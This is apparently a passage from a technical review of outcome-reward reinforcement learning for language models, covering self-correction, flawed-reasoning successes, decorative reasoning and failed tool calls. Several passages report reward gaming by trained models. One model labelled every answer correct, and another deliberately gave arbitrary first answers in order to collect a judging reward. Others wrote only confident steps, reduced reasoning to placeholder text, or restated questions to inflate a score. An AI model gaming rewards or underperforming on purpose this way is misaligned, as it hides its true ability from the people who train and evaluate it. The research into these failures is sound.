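*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had already split accuracy after revision this way. Lin and colleagues interpret the slope as the incentive to improve first-attempt accuracy. With an outcome reward, the average reward equals final accuracy, so raising first-attempt accuracy by one point raises the average reward by only $1-\rho-\delta$ points.

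Suppose a model's first answer is right 60% of the time, and in revising, it repairs half of its wrong answers and breaks a tenth of its correct ones. Its final accuracy is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.74$. If first-attempt accuracy rises ten points to 70% and the other two rates stay the same, final accuracy rises only four points, to 0.78.

The prefix values give the same result. The model ends up right 90% of the time after a correct first answer and 50% of the time after a wrong one, or 74% overall. The expected push towards the correct first answer is therefore $0.6 \times (0.9 - 0.74) = 0.096$, which is 40% of the $0.6 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.24$ it would be without a revision stage. The push would reverse only if $\rho + \delta$ exceeded 1. By itself, this weaker push should make first answers improve slowly, not get worse.

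First-attempt accuracy matters even less if the model can revise repeatedly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* that, with a constant repair rate $\rho$ and break rate $\delta$, each extra point of first-attempt accuracy adds $(1-\rho-\delta)^t$ points after $t$ rounds. In the example, ten extra points add 1.6 points after two rounds and 0.6 after three. Accuracy approaches $\rho/(\rho+\delta)$, here 83%, whatever the starting accuracy. In their experiments, final accuracy converged to the same level when they varied the starting accuracy.

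A reward for improvement alone is worse. If the reward is final correctness minus first correctness, its average is

$$\rho - (\rho+\delta)\,a$$

which falls as $a$ rises. In the example it drops from 0.14 to 0.08 when first-attempt accuracy goes from 60% to 70%. A wrong answer that the model then fixes earns 1, while an answer that was right all along earns nothing and can only lose a point if revision spoils it. The most profitable behaviour is to answer wrongly and then correct it. (SCoRe, an earlier method for training self-correction, uses a bonus for improvement but also constrains the first attempt.)

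### A video model that answers, checks and revises

Lin and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model that can process video. In the answer stage, the model sees a low-resolution preview of the whole video, requests up to eight sharper frames and chooses a multiple-choice answer. In the gate stage, it inspects those frames, gives a confidence score and decides whether to trust the answer, review the same frames or retrieve new ones. In the revise stage, it confirms or changes the answer. In one example, the first eight frames showed only two mugshots. The model then retrieved a frame showing a third mugshot, from more than four minutes into the video, and switched to the correct answer.

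Every training run began from the same checkpoint, which had been trained with supervision to follow the three stages. The outcome-trained version was then trained using a single advantage for each whole trajectory, based mainly on the final answer. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after revision on three benchmarks, and includes results for CoFiRe, the remedy Lin and colleagues propose.

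| Training | Video-MME | MLVU | LongVideoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 60.4 → 60.1 | 65.9 → 65.5 | 58.3 → 57.6 |
| Outcome reward | 60.3 → 60.8 | 65.9 → 67.8 | 57.9 → 61.2 |
| CoFiRe | 64.2 → 64.5 | 69.9 → 71.2 | 62.3 → 65.2 |

On Video-MME, outcome training raised the reflection gain (final accuracy minus first-attempt accuracy) from −0.3 to +0.5 points, while first-attempt accuracy stayed near 60%. The gain rose more on the other two benchmarks, again with almost no change in first-attempt accuracy. Revision therefore improved, either by correcting more wrong answers or by changing fewer right answers to wrong ones.

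When $a$ does change, the reflection gain is a bad way to compare models. On all three benchmarks, CoFiRe has a smaller gain than outcome training but a higher final accuracy, so choosing a checkpoint by reflection gain would have meant picking the less accurate model.

Lin and colleagues call the pattern "confidence erosion", where confidence means how often the first answer is right. The largest fall was 0.4 points, so "erosion" seems too strong a word for what is a stall in first-answer accuracy.

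The discount probably explains less of this stall than the paper suggests. One reason is that the reward combined the outcome with a bonus $c$ for each repaired answer, which lowers the value of a correct first answer to $1-\rho-\delta-c\rho$. With the rates in the worked example, that value is negative for any bonus above 0.8.

The discount also looks small in the finished system. CoFiRe sent 424 of the 2,700 Video-MME questions to a single round of retrieval, which fixed 56 answers and broke 47. Counting only these changes, revision repaired about 6% of all wrong answers on the benchmark and broke about 3% of all correct ones, so a correct first answer was worth about 0.91 points. Among the 424 questions, revision repaired 26% of wrong answers and broke 22% of correct ones, so a correct first answer was worth about half a point. The discount may have been larger in training, where the revise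 stage ran on every question.

Training was also short, with two questions per step for at most 1,000 steps. A weaker push over so few steps could easily look like no progress.

### Protecting the first answer

The first of CoFiRe's four changes gives each stage separate credit. Tokens in the first answer get an advantage based only on whether that answer was right, compared with the other first answers in the group. Tokens in the gate and revise stages get a reward of +1 for correcting a wrong answer, −1.5 for changing a right answer to a wrong one, and −0.2 for replacing one wrong answer with another, again relative to the group. When the model corrects a wrong first answer, that answer now gets a below-average score and the revision gets an above-average one.

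The second change sets a floor on first-attempt accuracy. If the running accuracy falls more than ten points below the original pretrained model's, the trainer gradually increases the weight on first attempts until accuracy recovers.

The third, anchoring, acts only on the token that names the chosen option. One extra training term raises the probability of the pretrained model's answer where that answer was correct. Another keeps the probabilities at that token close to the supervised checkpoint's.

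The fourth deals with conflicts between the stages, which share the same weights. Let $g_p$ be the gradient of the loss for the first answer and $g_r$ the gradient of the loss for the later stages. If they point in opposing directions, the trainer removes the conflicting part of $g_r$:

$$g_r' = g_r - \min\left(0,\ \frac{g_r \cdot g_p}{\lVert g_p \rVert^2}\right) g_p$$

If they agree, $g_r$ stays as it was. The protection is one-sided, since $g_p$ never gives way to $g_r$.

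CoFiRe beat outcome training by 4.1 points on first answers and 3.7 on final answers, averaged over the three benchmarks. On questions sent to retrieval, its repair rate was almost the same as outcome training's (26.3% against 26.6%), but its first answers were right 49.8% of the time, compared with 37.2%. Each model chose its own questions to check, so the comparison is only approximate, but the gains seem to come from making fewer mistakes rather than repairing more.

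Lin and colleagues added the components one at a time on Video-MME. Separate credit, the most direct test of the discount, raised first-attempt accuracy by 0.7 points of the total 3.9-point improvement. The 0.7 points amount to about 19 questions, and they trained each configuration only once. Anchoring to correct answers added 1.3 points, and gradient protection added 1.2. The floor added 0.1 points to first-attempt accuracy but slightly lowered final accuracy. The last step added another point by loosely restraining the later stages and doubling the sampling rate of questions the pretrained model had got wrong.

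These results are stronger evidence that the full method works than that each part works for the reason given. Anchoring may help by preventing drift, but it also trains the model directly on correct answers, which could help by itself. The software implements gradient protection by increasing the weight on the first-answer loss whenever the gradients conflict, so a heavier fixed weight might have achieved some of the same benefit.

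Discouraging revision by raising the penalty for a break from 1.5 to 2.0 cut the use of retrieval by a third and lowered final accuracy.

### Stalled first answers and impaired self-correction

Karpathy's complaint about reinforcing wrong steps could mean that training leaves a model's mistakes in place, or that it makes the model worse at recovering from them. In the video results, the outcome-trained model made about as many initial mistakes as before but improved more through revision, which supports the first interpretation and counts against the second.

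The two problems also counteract each other. If training damaged revision, $\rho$ would fall and a correct first answer would become more valuable, so training would favor correct first answers more strongly.

In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained language models to solve mathematics problems, judge their own answers and revise only those they judged wrong. When only the last output earned a reward, the model learned to call every answer correct, so it stopped revising. Its first-attempt accuracy on the training problems kept rising.

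The researchers also tried rewarding the judgement and the revised answer but not the first answer. The model then gave arbitrary first answers, labelled them wrong and solved the problem on the second attempt. An obviously bad answer is easy to judge correctly, so a poor first attempt helped the model earn the reward for judging. Final accuracy still rose normally, so a developer who tracked only that would have missed the arbitrary first answers.

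Revision can collapse in video systems too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Reflect-R1* that training all the stages together led the last one to copy the first answer. Lin and colleagues reused the training questions from *Reflect-R1*, but their outcome-trained model did not learn to copy its first answer, which may be because copying never earns a bonus for a repair.

### Free-form reasoning and code

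Unlike the video system, ordinary reasoning often has no explicit first answer and no new evidence to draw on when revising. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find every candidate answer in the written reasoning of eight models on five mathematics benchmarks. Over 90% of the reflections after a candidate answer left it unchanged, and in most cases under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection added between 1.4 and 3.5 points of accuracy. If a model started at 70% and never changed a correct answer to a wrong one, a gain of 3.5 points would mean it repaired only about 12% of its wrong first answers. The chance of repair would then only slightly reduce the advantage of a correct first answer.

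But this count leaves out repairs made before the first complete answer. A model may make an algebra slip and fix it two lines later, before reaching any answer, and the repair rate for such slips could be much higher. The formula also applies to them if $\rho$ is the chance of recovering from the slip and $\delta$ is the chance of failing after a correct step. So the discount may matter more for intermediate steps than for answers, though these figures can't show whether it does.

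In code and tool use, error messages make repair easier, so mistakes should do less harm. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on the same 191 histories containing tool-call errors. The trained model corrected the failed call in its next action 41.4% of the time, up from 27.2% before training. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Easier tasks may explain part of the difference, but the results suggest that errors do little harm only when the agent recovers from all of them.

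*MusaCoder* (2026), which trains models to write programs for graphics processors, shares Lin and colleagues' concern that rewarding the last or best attempt would encourage weak first attempts followed by heavy use of feedback. Its reward is three quarters the first attempt's score and one quarter the best score in the trajectory, plus a bonus for early success. If scores were 0 or 1 and the repair rate were 0.5, a correct first attempt would earn 0.875 more on average than a wrong one before the bonus, compared with 0.5 more under a best-attempt reward. Removing this scheme lowered the average share of correct programs from 88.6% to 83.5%. However, this stage of training updates only the first attempt's tokens, so it doesn't train repair directly.

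*Dr. Kernel* (2026) shows that training on several attempts does not have to weaken the first. It also trains models to write such programs, but it scores every attempt and credits each one with its own reward plus all later rewards. With two attempts and the rates from the worked example, a correct first attempt receives $1 + 0.9$ on average and a wrong one receives $0 + 0.5$. The difference is 1.4, compared with 0.4 when only the final result counts. In the experiments, this training produced better first attempts than single-attempt training. Removing the credit for later rewards made first attempts substantially worse, perhaps because those rewards help distinguish a nearly correct program from a hopeless one.

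## Correct answers reached through wrong reasoning

Unlike a program crash, a wrong step in a written argument leaves no error message in the trajectory, so if the final answer happens to be right, nothing marks the step as a mistake.

*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a flawed positive as a trajectory whose final answer is correct but which contains at least one logically invalid reasoning step. For example, a model asked to count the whole numbers from 5 to 12, including both ends, might subtract 5 from 12 and forget to add 1. If it also miscalculates the difference as 8 instead of 7, the two errors cancel and its answer is correct.

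Qwen2.5-Math-7B made several errors on a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, but still reached the correct answer. In the problem, Alice chooses a set of positive whole numbers, and Bob lists every finite set of positive whole numbers whose largest member is one of Alice's. Bob's list has 2,024 sets, and the task is to find the sum of Alice's numbers. Each of Alice's numbers $a$ accounts for $2^{a-1}$ of Bob's sets. The model subtracted 1 from each count to exclude the empty set, which was never included. It then assumed that Alice's numbers ran from 1 to some $n$, found no $n$ that worked, chose 10 anyway, and added the numbers from 1 to 10 to get 55. Alice's numbers are 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11, which also add up to 55.

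In another of Ding and colleagues' examples, Llama-3.3-70B made an algebra mistake and got the wrong cubic equation. It tried 5 as a solution, calculated that 5 didn't work, wrote several times that something had gone wrong, and then gave 5 as its final answer, which was correct. The model had detected a problem without fixing it, and an outcome reward would reinforce every token, including those that gave an answer its own working had just ruled out.

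### A share that stays near 30%

Ding and colleagues first tested three models before the new training: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. Another reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, checked the solutions that reached the right answer and found flaws in 20% to 40% of them, depending on which model wrote them.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with outcome rewards on DAPO-Math, a collection of about 17,000 problems with whole-number answers. Accuracy rose steadily, but the share of correct answers reached through flawed reasoning (flawed positives) stayed at around 30%. This is a little surprising because flawed positives were most common on problems that a model rarely solved, so one might expect their share to fall as the model improves.

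In a further trial, Ding and colleagues gave flawed positives (correct answers reached through wrong reasoning) the same reward as wrong answers. Scores on the 2024 AIME rose more slowly at first but ended well above those from ordinary training. They conclude that flawed positives help early on, when the model can't yet produce sound solutions, but hold it back later. The slow start is partly due to how GRPO works. If the only correct answers in a group are flawed, a full penalty gives every trajectory the same reward, so the group provides no training signal.

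### A judge that looks for the first error

Qwen3-32B is too slow to check every trajectory during training, so Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct as a smaller judge. To build the training data, they took solutions with correct final answers from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and had Qwen3-32B look for the first error in each. They ran this search three times per solution and kept only the solutions for which all three runs gave the same location.

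Small judges tend to be too critical. Before training, the four-billion-parameter model caught 98% of the flawed solutions in a test set, but about 31% of the solutions it flagged were sound. Such models often object to trivial matters like an unsimplified fraction. A judge that only has to answer yes or no can also guess, which would be a flawed positive in its own right. Ding and colleagues therefore reward the judge for finding the error as well. It gets +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, and when it correctly identifies a solution as flawed it also loses

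$$\frac{|\hat{t} - t|}{n}$$

where $t$ is the step with the first error, $\hat{t}$ is the step the judge picked and $n$ is the number of steps. If the first error is in step 3 of 10 and the judge picks step 7, its reward is 0.6. After this training, 87.5% of its flags were right and it caught 91.4% of flawed solutions, slightly better on both counts than Qwen3-32B.

The judge's verdict then changes the reward in the main training run:

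$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{correct answer, no flaw found} \\ 1-\lambda & \text{correct answer, flaw found} \\ -1 & \text{wrong answer} \end{cases}$$

With the default $\lambda = 1$, a flagged solution gets a reward of 0, and the mean reward of a group is the share of sound solutions minus the share of wrong answers. A flagged solution's advantage is therefore positive while wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, and becomes negative once there are more sound solutions than wrong answers. This switch happens separately for each problem, so it doesn't need to be scheduled.

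Suppose a group of eight has one sound solution, two flawed positives and five wrong answers. The flawed positives get an advantage of +0.71, compared with +2.12 for the sound solution. Under ordinary GRPO, all three would get +1.29. Later in training, the model produces five sound solutions, two flawed positives and one wrong answer for the same problem. The flawed positives now get −0.71, whereas ordinary GRPO would give them +0.38.

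The value of $\lambda$ determines when the switch happens: it comes when the ratio of sound solutions to wrong answers passes $2/\lambda - 1$. The seven-billion-parameter model scored 32.1 on the benchmark with no penalty, 34.6 when the switch came at a ratio of two, 36.8 at one and 39.6 at one half. Earlier switches gave higher scores throughout this range, which suggests that flawed positives stop being useful fairly soon.

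The main experiment used Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows accuracy and the share of correct answers whose reasoning Qwen3-32B judged to be flawed, both in per cent. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed share, ordinary training | Flawed share, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9 | 42.4 | 15.5 | 7.1 |
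| AIME 2025 | 29.5 | 33.5 | 10.9 | 1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0 | 53.1 | 45.7 | 42.0 |

FAPO raised average accuracy across six benchmarks, including one for programming, from 51.0% to 54.8%. Solutions did not get longer, and training took less than 20% more time. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose by 3.5 points, while the share of attempts that were both correct and sound rose by about 6.5 points. Correct answers with flawed reasoning are much more common on GPQA-Diamond, probably because a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and FAPO barely reduced their share.

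### How far to trust the judge

The shares of flawed solutions in the table come from Qwen3-32B, which also labelled the judge's training data, so some of the improvement could come from the model learning to write in a way that these judges accept. Ding and colleagues also checked 60 solutions with correct answers from each model by hand, and found flawed reasoning in 15 after ordinary training and 9 after FAPO. This difference favours FAPO but is small enough to be chance. The accuracy gains are better evidence because they don't depend on any judge.

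The judge's mistakes also matter more as training reduces the share of flawed solutions. Suppose 30 of every 100 solutions with correct answers have flawed reasoning. At the accuracy reported above, the judge would catch about 27 of them and wrongly flag about 4 of the 70 sound ones. If the flawed share fell to 5% and the judge still flagged sound solutions at the same rate, more than half of its flags would be wrong. The penalty would then mostly add noise or, worse, systematically discourage the kinds of sound reasoning that the judge wrongly flags.

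Finer-grained scores are easier to exploit. When Ding and colleagues rewarded the proportion of steps before the first error, the model learned to write down only the steps it was confident about. Scores rose at first and then stalled.

The definition of a flawed positive also makes no exception for mistakes that the model later repairs. A solution that corrects itself still contains an invalid step, so a strict judge would flag it. Ding and colleagues partly accept this. They consider self-correction helpful early in training but write that a solution whose success depends heavily on long reasoning could also count as a flawed positive. Their trained model did shift to shorter solutions over time, which they interpret as the model solving problems directly instead of correcting itself. Length is only a rough proxy for self-correction, and fewer mistakes would also make solutions shorter.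 But penalizing flawed positives could raise first-attempt accuracy while discouraging the model from repairing its mistakes, and we can't tell from the final scores alone whether this happened.

### Counting only sound solutions

Wen and colleagues, whose theorem says that GRPO favours sound reasoning on average, also measured whether it does. They started from a puzzle in earlier work. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but with enough attempts the original model often catches up or even overtakes it. The usual measure here is Pass@K, the probability that at least one of $K$ attempts is right. If a model makes $G$ attempts at a problem and $C$ are correct, the estimate is

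$$\text{Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-C}{K} \Big/ \binom{G}{K}$$

Some researchers concluded that training only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the original model's successes were flawed positives. In the Pass@K formula, they replaced $C$, the number of attempts with a correct answer, with $D$, the number with both a correct answer and sound reasoning. They called the result CoT-Pass@K, where CoT means chain of thought, the written reasoning. If four of eight attempts are correct but only one of these is sound, Pass@2 is 79% and CoT-Pass@2 is 25%.

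The researchers judged the reasoning with an eight-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its larger R1 model. The model checked each solution three times, and they reported results under three rules, which required at least one, most, or all of the checks to pass. One model reading the same text three times will probably repeat some of its errors, so even requiring all three checks to pass is less likely to catch a flawed solution than it would be if the errors were independent. The researchers also confirmed the model's verdicts by hand on some of the hardest problems.

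They then compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The original model caught up on Pass@K, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every value of $K$ on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The 2025 result is more convincing because the competition took place after the original model's training data ended. In one solution to a 2024 problem that the judge rejected, the original model reached the correct answer, 480, even though it assumed that a rhombus was a square and put the intersection of its diagonals on a curve instead of at the origin, where the problem placed it.

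The trained model's advantage was small on two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, where the original model could already solve most problems within a few attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the trained model was no better than the original. Wen and colleagues suggest that its training on problems with whole-number answers did not transfer to Minerva.

They also repeated the training run to see when sound reasoning improves. Their version reached about 44% on the 2024 AIME, below the 50% or more that the original developers had reported. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps onward, on both easy and hard training problems, and CoT-Pass@K on the 2024 AIME improved noticeably within 20 steps. However, progress was slow. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial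 fraction of those correct answers still came from flawed reasoning.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Training can produce more sound solutions even if the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stays the same. Suppose accuracy rises from 20% to 60% while 30% of correct answers still have flawed reasoning. Attempts that are both correct and sound triple, from 14% to 42% of all attempts. This increase would raise CoT-Pass@K and is consistent with the theorem.

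But flawed positives also triple, from 6% of attempts to 18%. If sound reasoning always reaches the right answer, flawed reasoning shrinks from 86% of attempts to 58%, while its success rate rises from 7% to 31%. Wen and colleagues expected that success rate to fall during training as the model lost its spurious shortcuts, but a constant flawed share of correct answers implies that it rises. Training removes the flawed reasoning that fails, so more of what remains reaches the right answer, like the shortcut in the earlier example that succeeded 90% of the time.

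Ding and colleagues found that the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed flat, whereas Wen and colleagues found that it fell. The two studies used models of different sizes (7 billion and 32 billion parameters) and different judges. Wen and colleagues also instructed their judge to look for missing steps and incomplete justifications, so the two judges may count different things as flawed.

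The method of averaging could explain some of the difference too. Wen and colleagues calculated the sound share for each problem and then averaged over problems. Ding and colleagues appear to have pooled all correct answers, which gives more weight to problems the model solves often. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard:

| | Easy: solved | Easy: flawed share | Hard: solved | Hard: flawed share | Pooled flawed share | Average over problems |
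|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 20% | 10% | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| After | 90% | 10% | 50% | 66% | 30% | 38% |

Reasoning improves on both kinds of problem, but the pooled share stays the same because more of the correct answers now come from hard problems. So both groups of researchers could have observed the same improvement and reported different trends.

Some evidence suggests that progress is uneven across problems. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, trained three small models and looked at problems that each model initially solved less than 10% of the time. Among the problems answered correctly at least once, accuracy improved smoothly on roughly half. It stayed below 10% on the others, even though training had rewarded some correct answers. GPT-5-mini scored the reasoning behind correct answers from one of the models,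 Qwen2.5-0.5B. Reasoning quality rose substantially on the problems the model learned and stayed low on many of those it didn't. In one case, the model treated a solid region as a flat square, with corners that the problem had ruled out, and still got the right volume.

These stubborn problems produce too few correct answers to explain a flat pooled share by themselves, but they are evidence against the idea that flawed positives always lead towards sound reasoning. Chen and colleagues ensured that one of every eight attempts in the update was correct, reusing old successes when needed, and the model still didn't learn these problems. Training on them alone with groups of 64 didn't help either. Rewarding a lucky answer more often apparently doesn't teach the model much if the reasoning behind it doesn't generalise.

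All of these results depend on models that judge reasoning, and such judges have known weaknesses. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) lists several. One, found by Mittal and Arike, is that judges are much better at recognising that a solution contains an error than at locating it. This is a particular concern for FAPO's judge because its training reward depends on locating the error.

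### Reasoning that doesn't affect the answer

So far, the assumption has been that the model uses its written reasoning to reach its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this with two measures. The first, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), cuts the reasoning off after $k$ tokens and makes the model answer immediately. Let $p_k$ be the probability it then gives to the answer it originally chose, and $p_T$ the probability with all $T$ tokens in place. CIR is the average difference between them:

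$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ (here, distributions over whether the model gives that answer). If the model's answer is already fixed before it starts to reason, CIR is close to zero.

The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could reach an answer from the reasoning. Software removes the answer from the text, and a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, tries to infer it, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass with steps missing. Neither measure checks whether the reasoning is valid. The model's answer can depend on flawed reasoning or be unaffected by sound reasoning.

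Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 separate tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored puzzles and exercises. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63% of the other tasks.

The likely explanation is that the model didn't need to reason on many of these tasks. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, training it to answer immediately was about five points better, on average, than training it with reasoning. On tasks where either measure ended up high, training with reasoning was 18 points better. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the causal role of written reasoning to task difficulty. When Yu and colleagues trained on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems,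 CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%.

When causal importance is so low that the reasoning has no influence on the answer, valid and invalid steps have the same prefix value, so outcome rewards do not favour good reasoning over bad, or over none. In one run with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the reasoning on a number puzzle called futoshiki shrank to "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt.

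### Two remedies

Yu and colleagues' first remedy was to train the model on good reasoning before reinforcement learning. They picked eight tasks on which CIR and SR had both ended near zero, collected worked solutions from a stronger model, o3-mini, and trained the small model to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers. Without these examples, CIR fell to about 0.05 during reinforcement learning, SR fell below 0.1, and accuracy levelled off at about 30%. With 64 examples, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65. With 512, SR reached about 0.75. With the larger sets of examples, accuracy ended between about 50% and 63%.

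This result complicates the idea that these tasks didn't need reasoning, because good reasoning would have helped. The model rarely produced any, so outcome rewards had little to reinforce and the model learned to answer directly. For the same reason, training can't reinforce a bug fix that never appears in the sampled group.

Their second remedy, which needs no examples, adds either SR or CIR to the outcome reward with equal weight. Rewarding one generally improved the other too, and final accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its SR by repeating the question in its reasoning, so the researchers also used a stricter version that removes any restatement, and the gains remained. But on tasks where the model started near zero, the extra reward did not reliably raise accuracy. The reward changes how the model uses and presents its reasoning without adding information about how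 to solve the task.

### Larger models

Yu and colleagues' other models ranged from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The smallest ended with low scores on most tasks, while the largest more often ended with a higher SR, although its CIR was still near zero on some tasks. This suggests the problem shrinks with scale, but all of these models are small by current standards.

The closest thing to a test on larger models is *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026), which studied 25 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. The models tracked four letters through a series of swaps between boxes, writing down the arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one arrangement in the model's working with a wrong one and let the model continue. The smallest Qwen3 models gave the answer implied by the edit 16% to 18% of the time, and the largest did so 97% to 100% of the time. From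 four billion parameters upwards, post-training made almost no difference, at most 0.03 on problems where the model's own working had been correct up to that point.

This isn't a replication of Yu and colleagues' experiment. With four or more swaps, no model could do the task without writing out the steps, so the written reasoning had to matter. The comparison also covered all of Qwen3's post-training, not just reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. Still, the result makes it less likely that such training generally disconnects answers from reasoning when the reasoning is necessary.

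High reliance on written steps also has a drawback, because a model that faithfully follows a wrong step is failing to correct it. None of Xin's models returned to the right arrangement more than 6% of the time. This makes some other findings hard to interpret. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) cites work by Jia and Mu in which models followed a corrupted step less often after post-training for reasoning. Their answers may have come to depend less on their reasoning, or the models may have become better at detecting and repairing errors.

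Soundness may also improve with scale. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) discusses earlier work in which models gave correct answers about 16 percentage points more often than correct reasoning, and a 2024 study in which the gap widened with model size. In its own tests, however, the gap was smaller for the best and largest models. These tests compare different models rather than the same model before and after reinforcement learning, so they can't separate the effect of outcome rewards from that of better pre-training.

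## Faulty code inside successful trajectories

When a model solves problems by writing and running Python, researchers can count its failed calls without a judge and track the count during training. The count excludes programs that run but give a wrong result.

Failed code is common in correct answers. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) looks at a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model after reinforcement learning with a Python interpreter. The model answered 60 AIME problems 16 times each. At least one program failed to run in 39.4% of the 345 correct answers and in 64.0% of the 615 wrong ones. Answers with failed code were right 26% of the time, compared with 49% for answers without it. This gap should make the average update discourage failed code. But hard problems probably cause both crashes and wrong answers, so the crashes themselves may reduce accuracy less than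 the gap suggests.

The model rarely got failed code to work. Every program ran in 60.6% of the correct answers, and the last program ran in 65.5%, so only about 5% contained a crash followed by a working final program. In 34.5% of the correct answers the last program failed, so the model must have reached the right answer some other way. If anything, reinforcing those answers teaches the model to write broken code and carry on without it instead of fixing it.

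During training, the share of programs that ran without errors rose for about 100 steps and then fell steadily, while accuracy kept improving. The researchers were gradually allowing more runs per answer, and they suggest that the model was using the extra runs to revise its code more often. A rising share of failed calls therefore does not always mean that a model is getting worse.

### Keeping the cleaner successes

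Shang and colleagues measured how often tool calls failed in trajectories that earned a reward. Under plain GRPO, this rate fell at first and then levelled off at about 15% for Qwen2.5-32B and 10% for Qwen3-14B. They attribute this to the outcome reward, which they think teaches the model to treat errors as acceptable and to write long, untidy solutions.

The plateau supports a weaker claim. The share of failed calls fell before levelling off, whereas it should have risen if the updates had favoured failed calls on average. One would expect a plateau if the updates had come to discourage errors only very weakly, as they do when a model usually recovers from its crashes. The mix of problems may also contribute, as it may for flawed positives, because later in training more of the rewarded trajectories come from hard problems, which probably need more complicated programs.

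Their remedy, GRPO-RoC (for "resample on correct"), keeps the same reward but changes which trajectories enter the update. The model makes 32 attempts at each problem, and the software keeps half of the correct attempts and half of the wrong ones. It samples the wrong attempts uniformly, to preserve a variety of failures, and the correct ones with probability inversely proportional to a penalty score. The trainer then calculates ordinary GRPO advantages from the remaining 16 attempts, with rewards of 0 and 1.

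The main part of the penalty score is the error ratio:

$$p_{\text{err}} = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if the trajectory has no tool calls} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\text{failed tool calls}}{\text{all tool calls}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A second part of the score adds as much as 1 for formatting problems, such as giving several final answers or none in the required tags. In the coding example, the trajectory that ran the same bug three times before fixing it has an error ratio of 0.75. A trajectory with one failure in four calls has a ratio of 0.25 and is three times as likely to be drawn. The default of 0.5 is meant to encourage tool use, since a model could otherwise get a perfect score by never running any code. A trajectory with no errors has a score of zero, so the rule, taken literally, always picks it first.

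This filter trains the model to avoid crashes even when they don't affect the outcome. Suppose 16 of the 32 attempts succeed, and half of the successes and half of the failures contain a crash. If all 32 attempts entered the update, the crashing programs would get +1 eight times and −1 eight times, for a total of zero, so the outcome reward would neither encourage nor discourage crashes. With the filter, the update keeps the eight successes without crashes and eight of the failures, about four of which contain a crash. The crashing programs then get a total of about −4, while the programs that ran get +8 from the successes and −4 from the failures, for a total of about +4.

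So the filter acts like a mild penalty for errors, but unlike an explicit penalty, it can only drop a successful trajectory from the update, never give it a negative advantage. The filter is also weakest when successes are rare, which is when a lucky one has the most influence. If only one of the 32 attempts succeeds, the software must keep it alongside 15 failures, however bad its code. That success then gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, the highest possible in a group of 16.

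The share of failed calls in rewarded trajectories kept falling under GRPO-RoC for both models. In a 300-step comparison on the 14-billion-parameter model, GRPO-RoC scored higher than plain GRPO on the 2024 and 2025 AIME throughout and produced considerably shorter responses.

Some of this advantage may come from GRPO-RoC making 32 attempts per problem, while plain GRPO made 16. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, 32 attempts have a 48% chance of including at least one success, compared with 28% for 16 attempts, so oversampling alone produces more groups with both successes and failures. A run that made 32 attempts and kept half of the successes and half of the failures at random would separate the effect of oversampling from that of filtering. *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also removes trajectories in which tool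 calls failed, and credits this filtering for the fact that most of its model's code runs.

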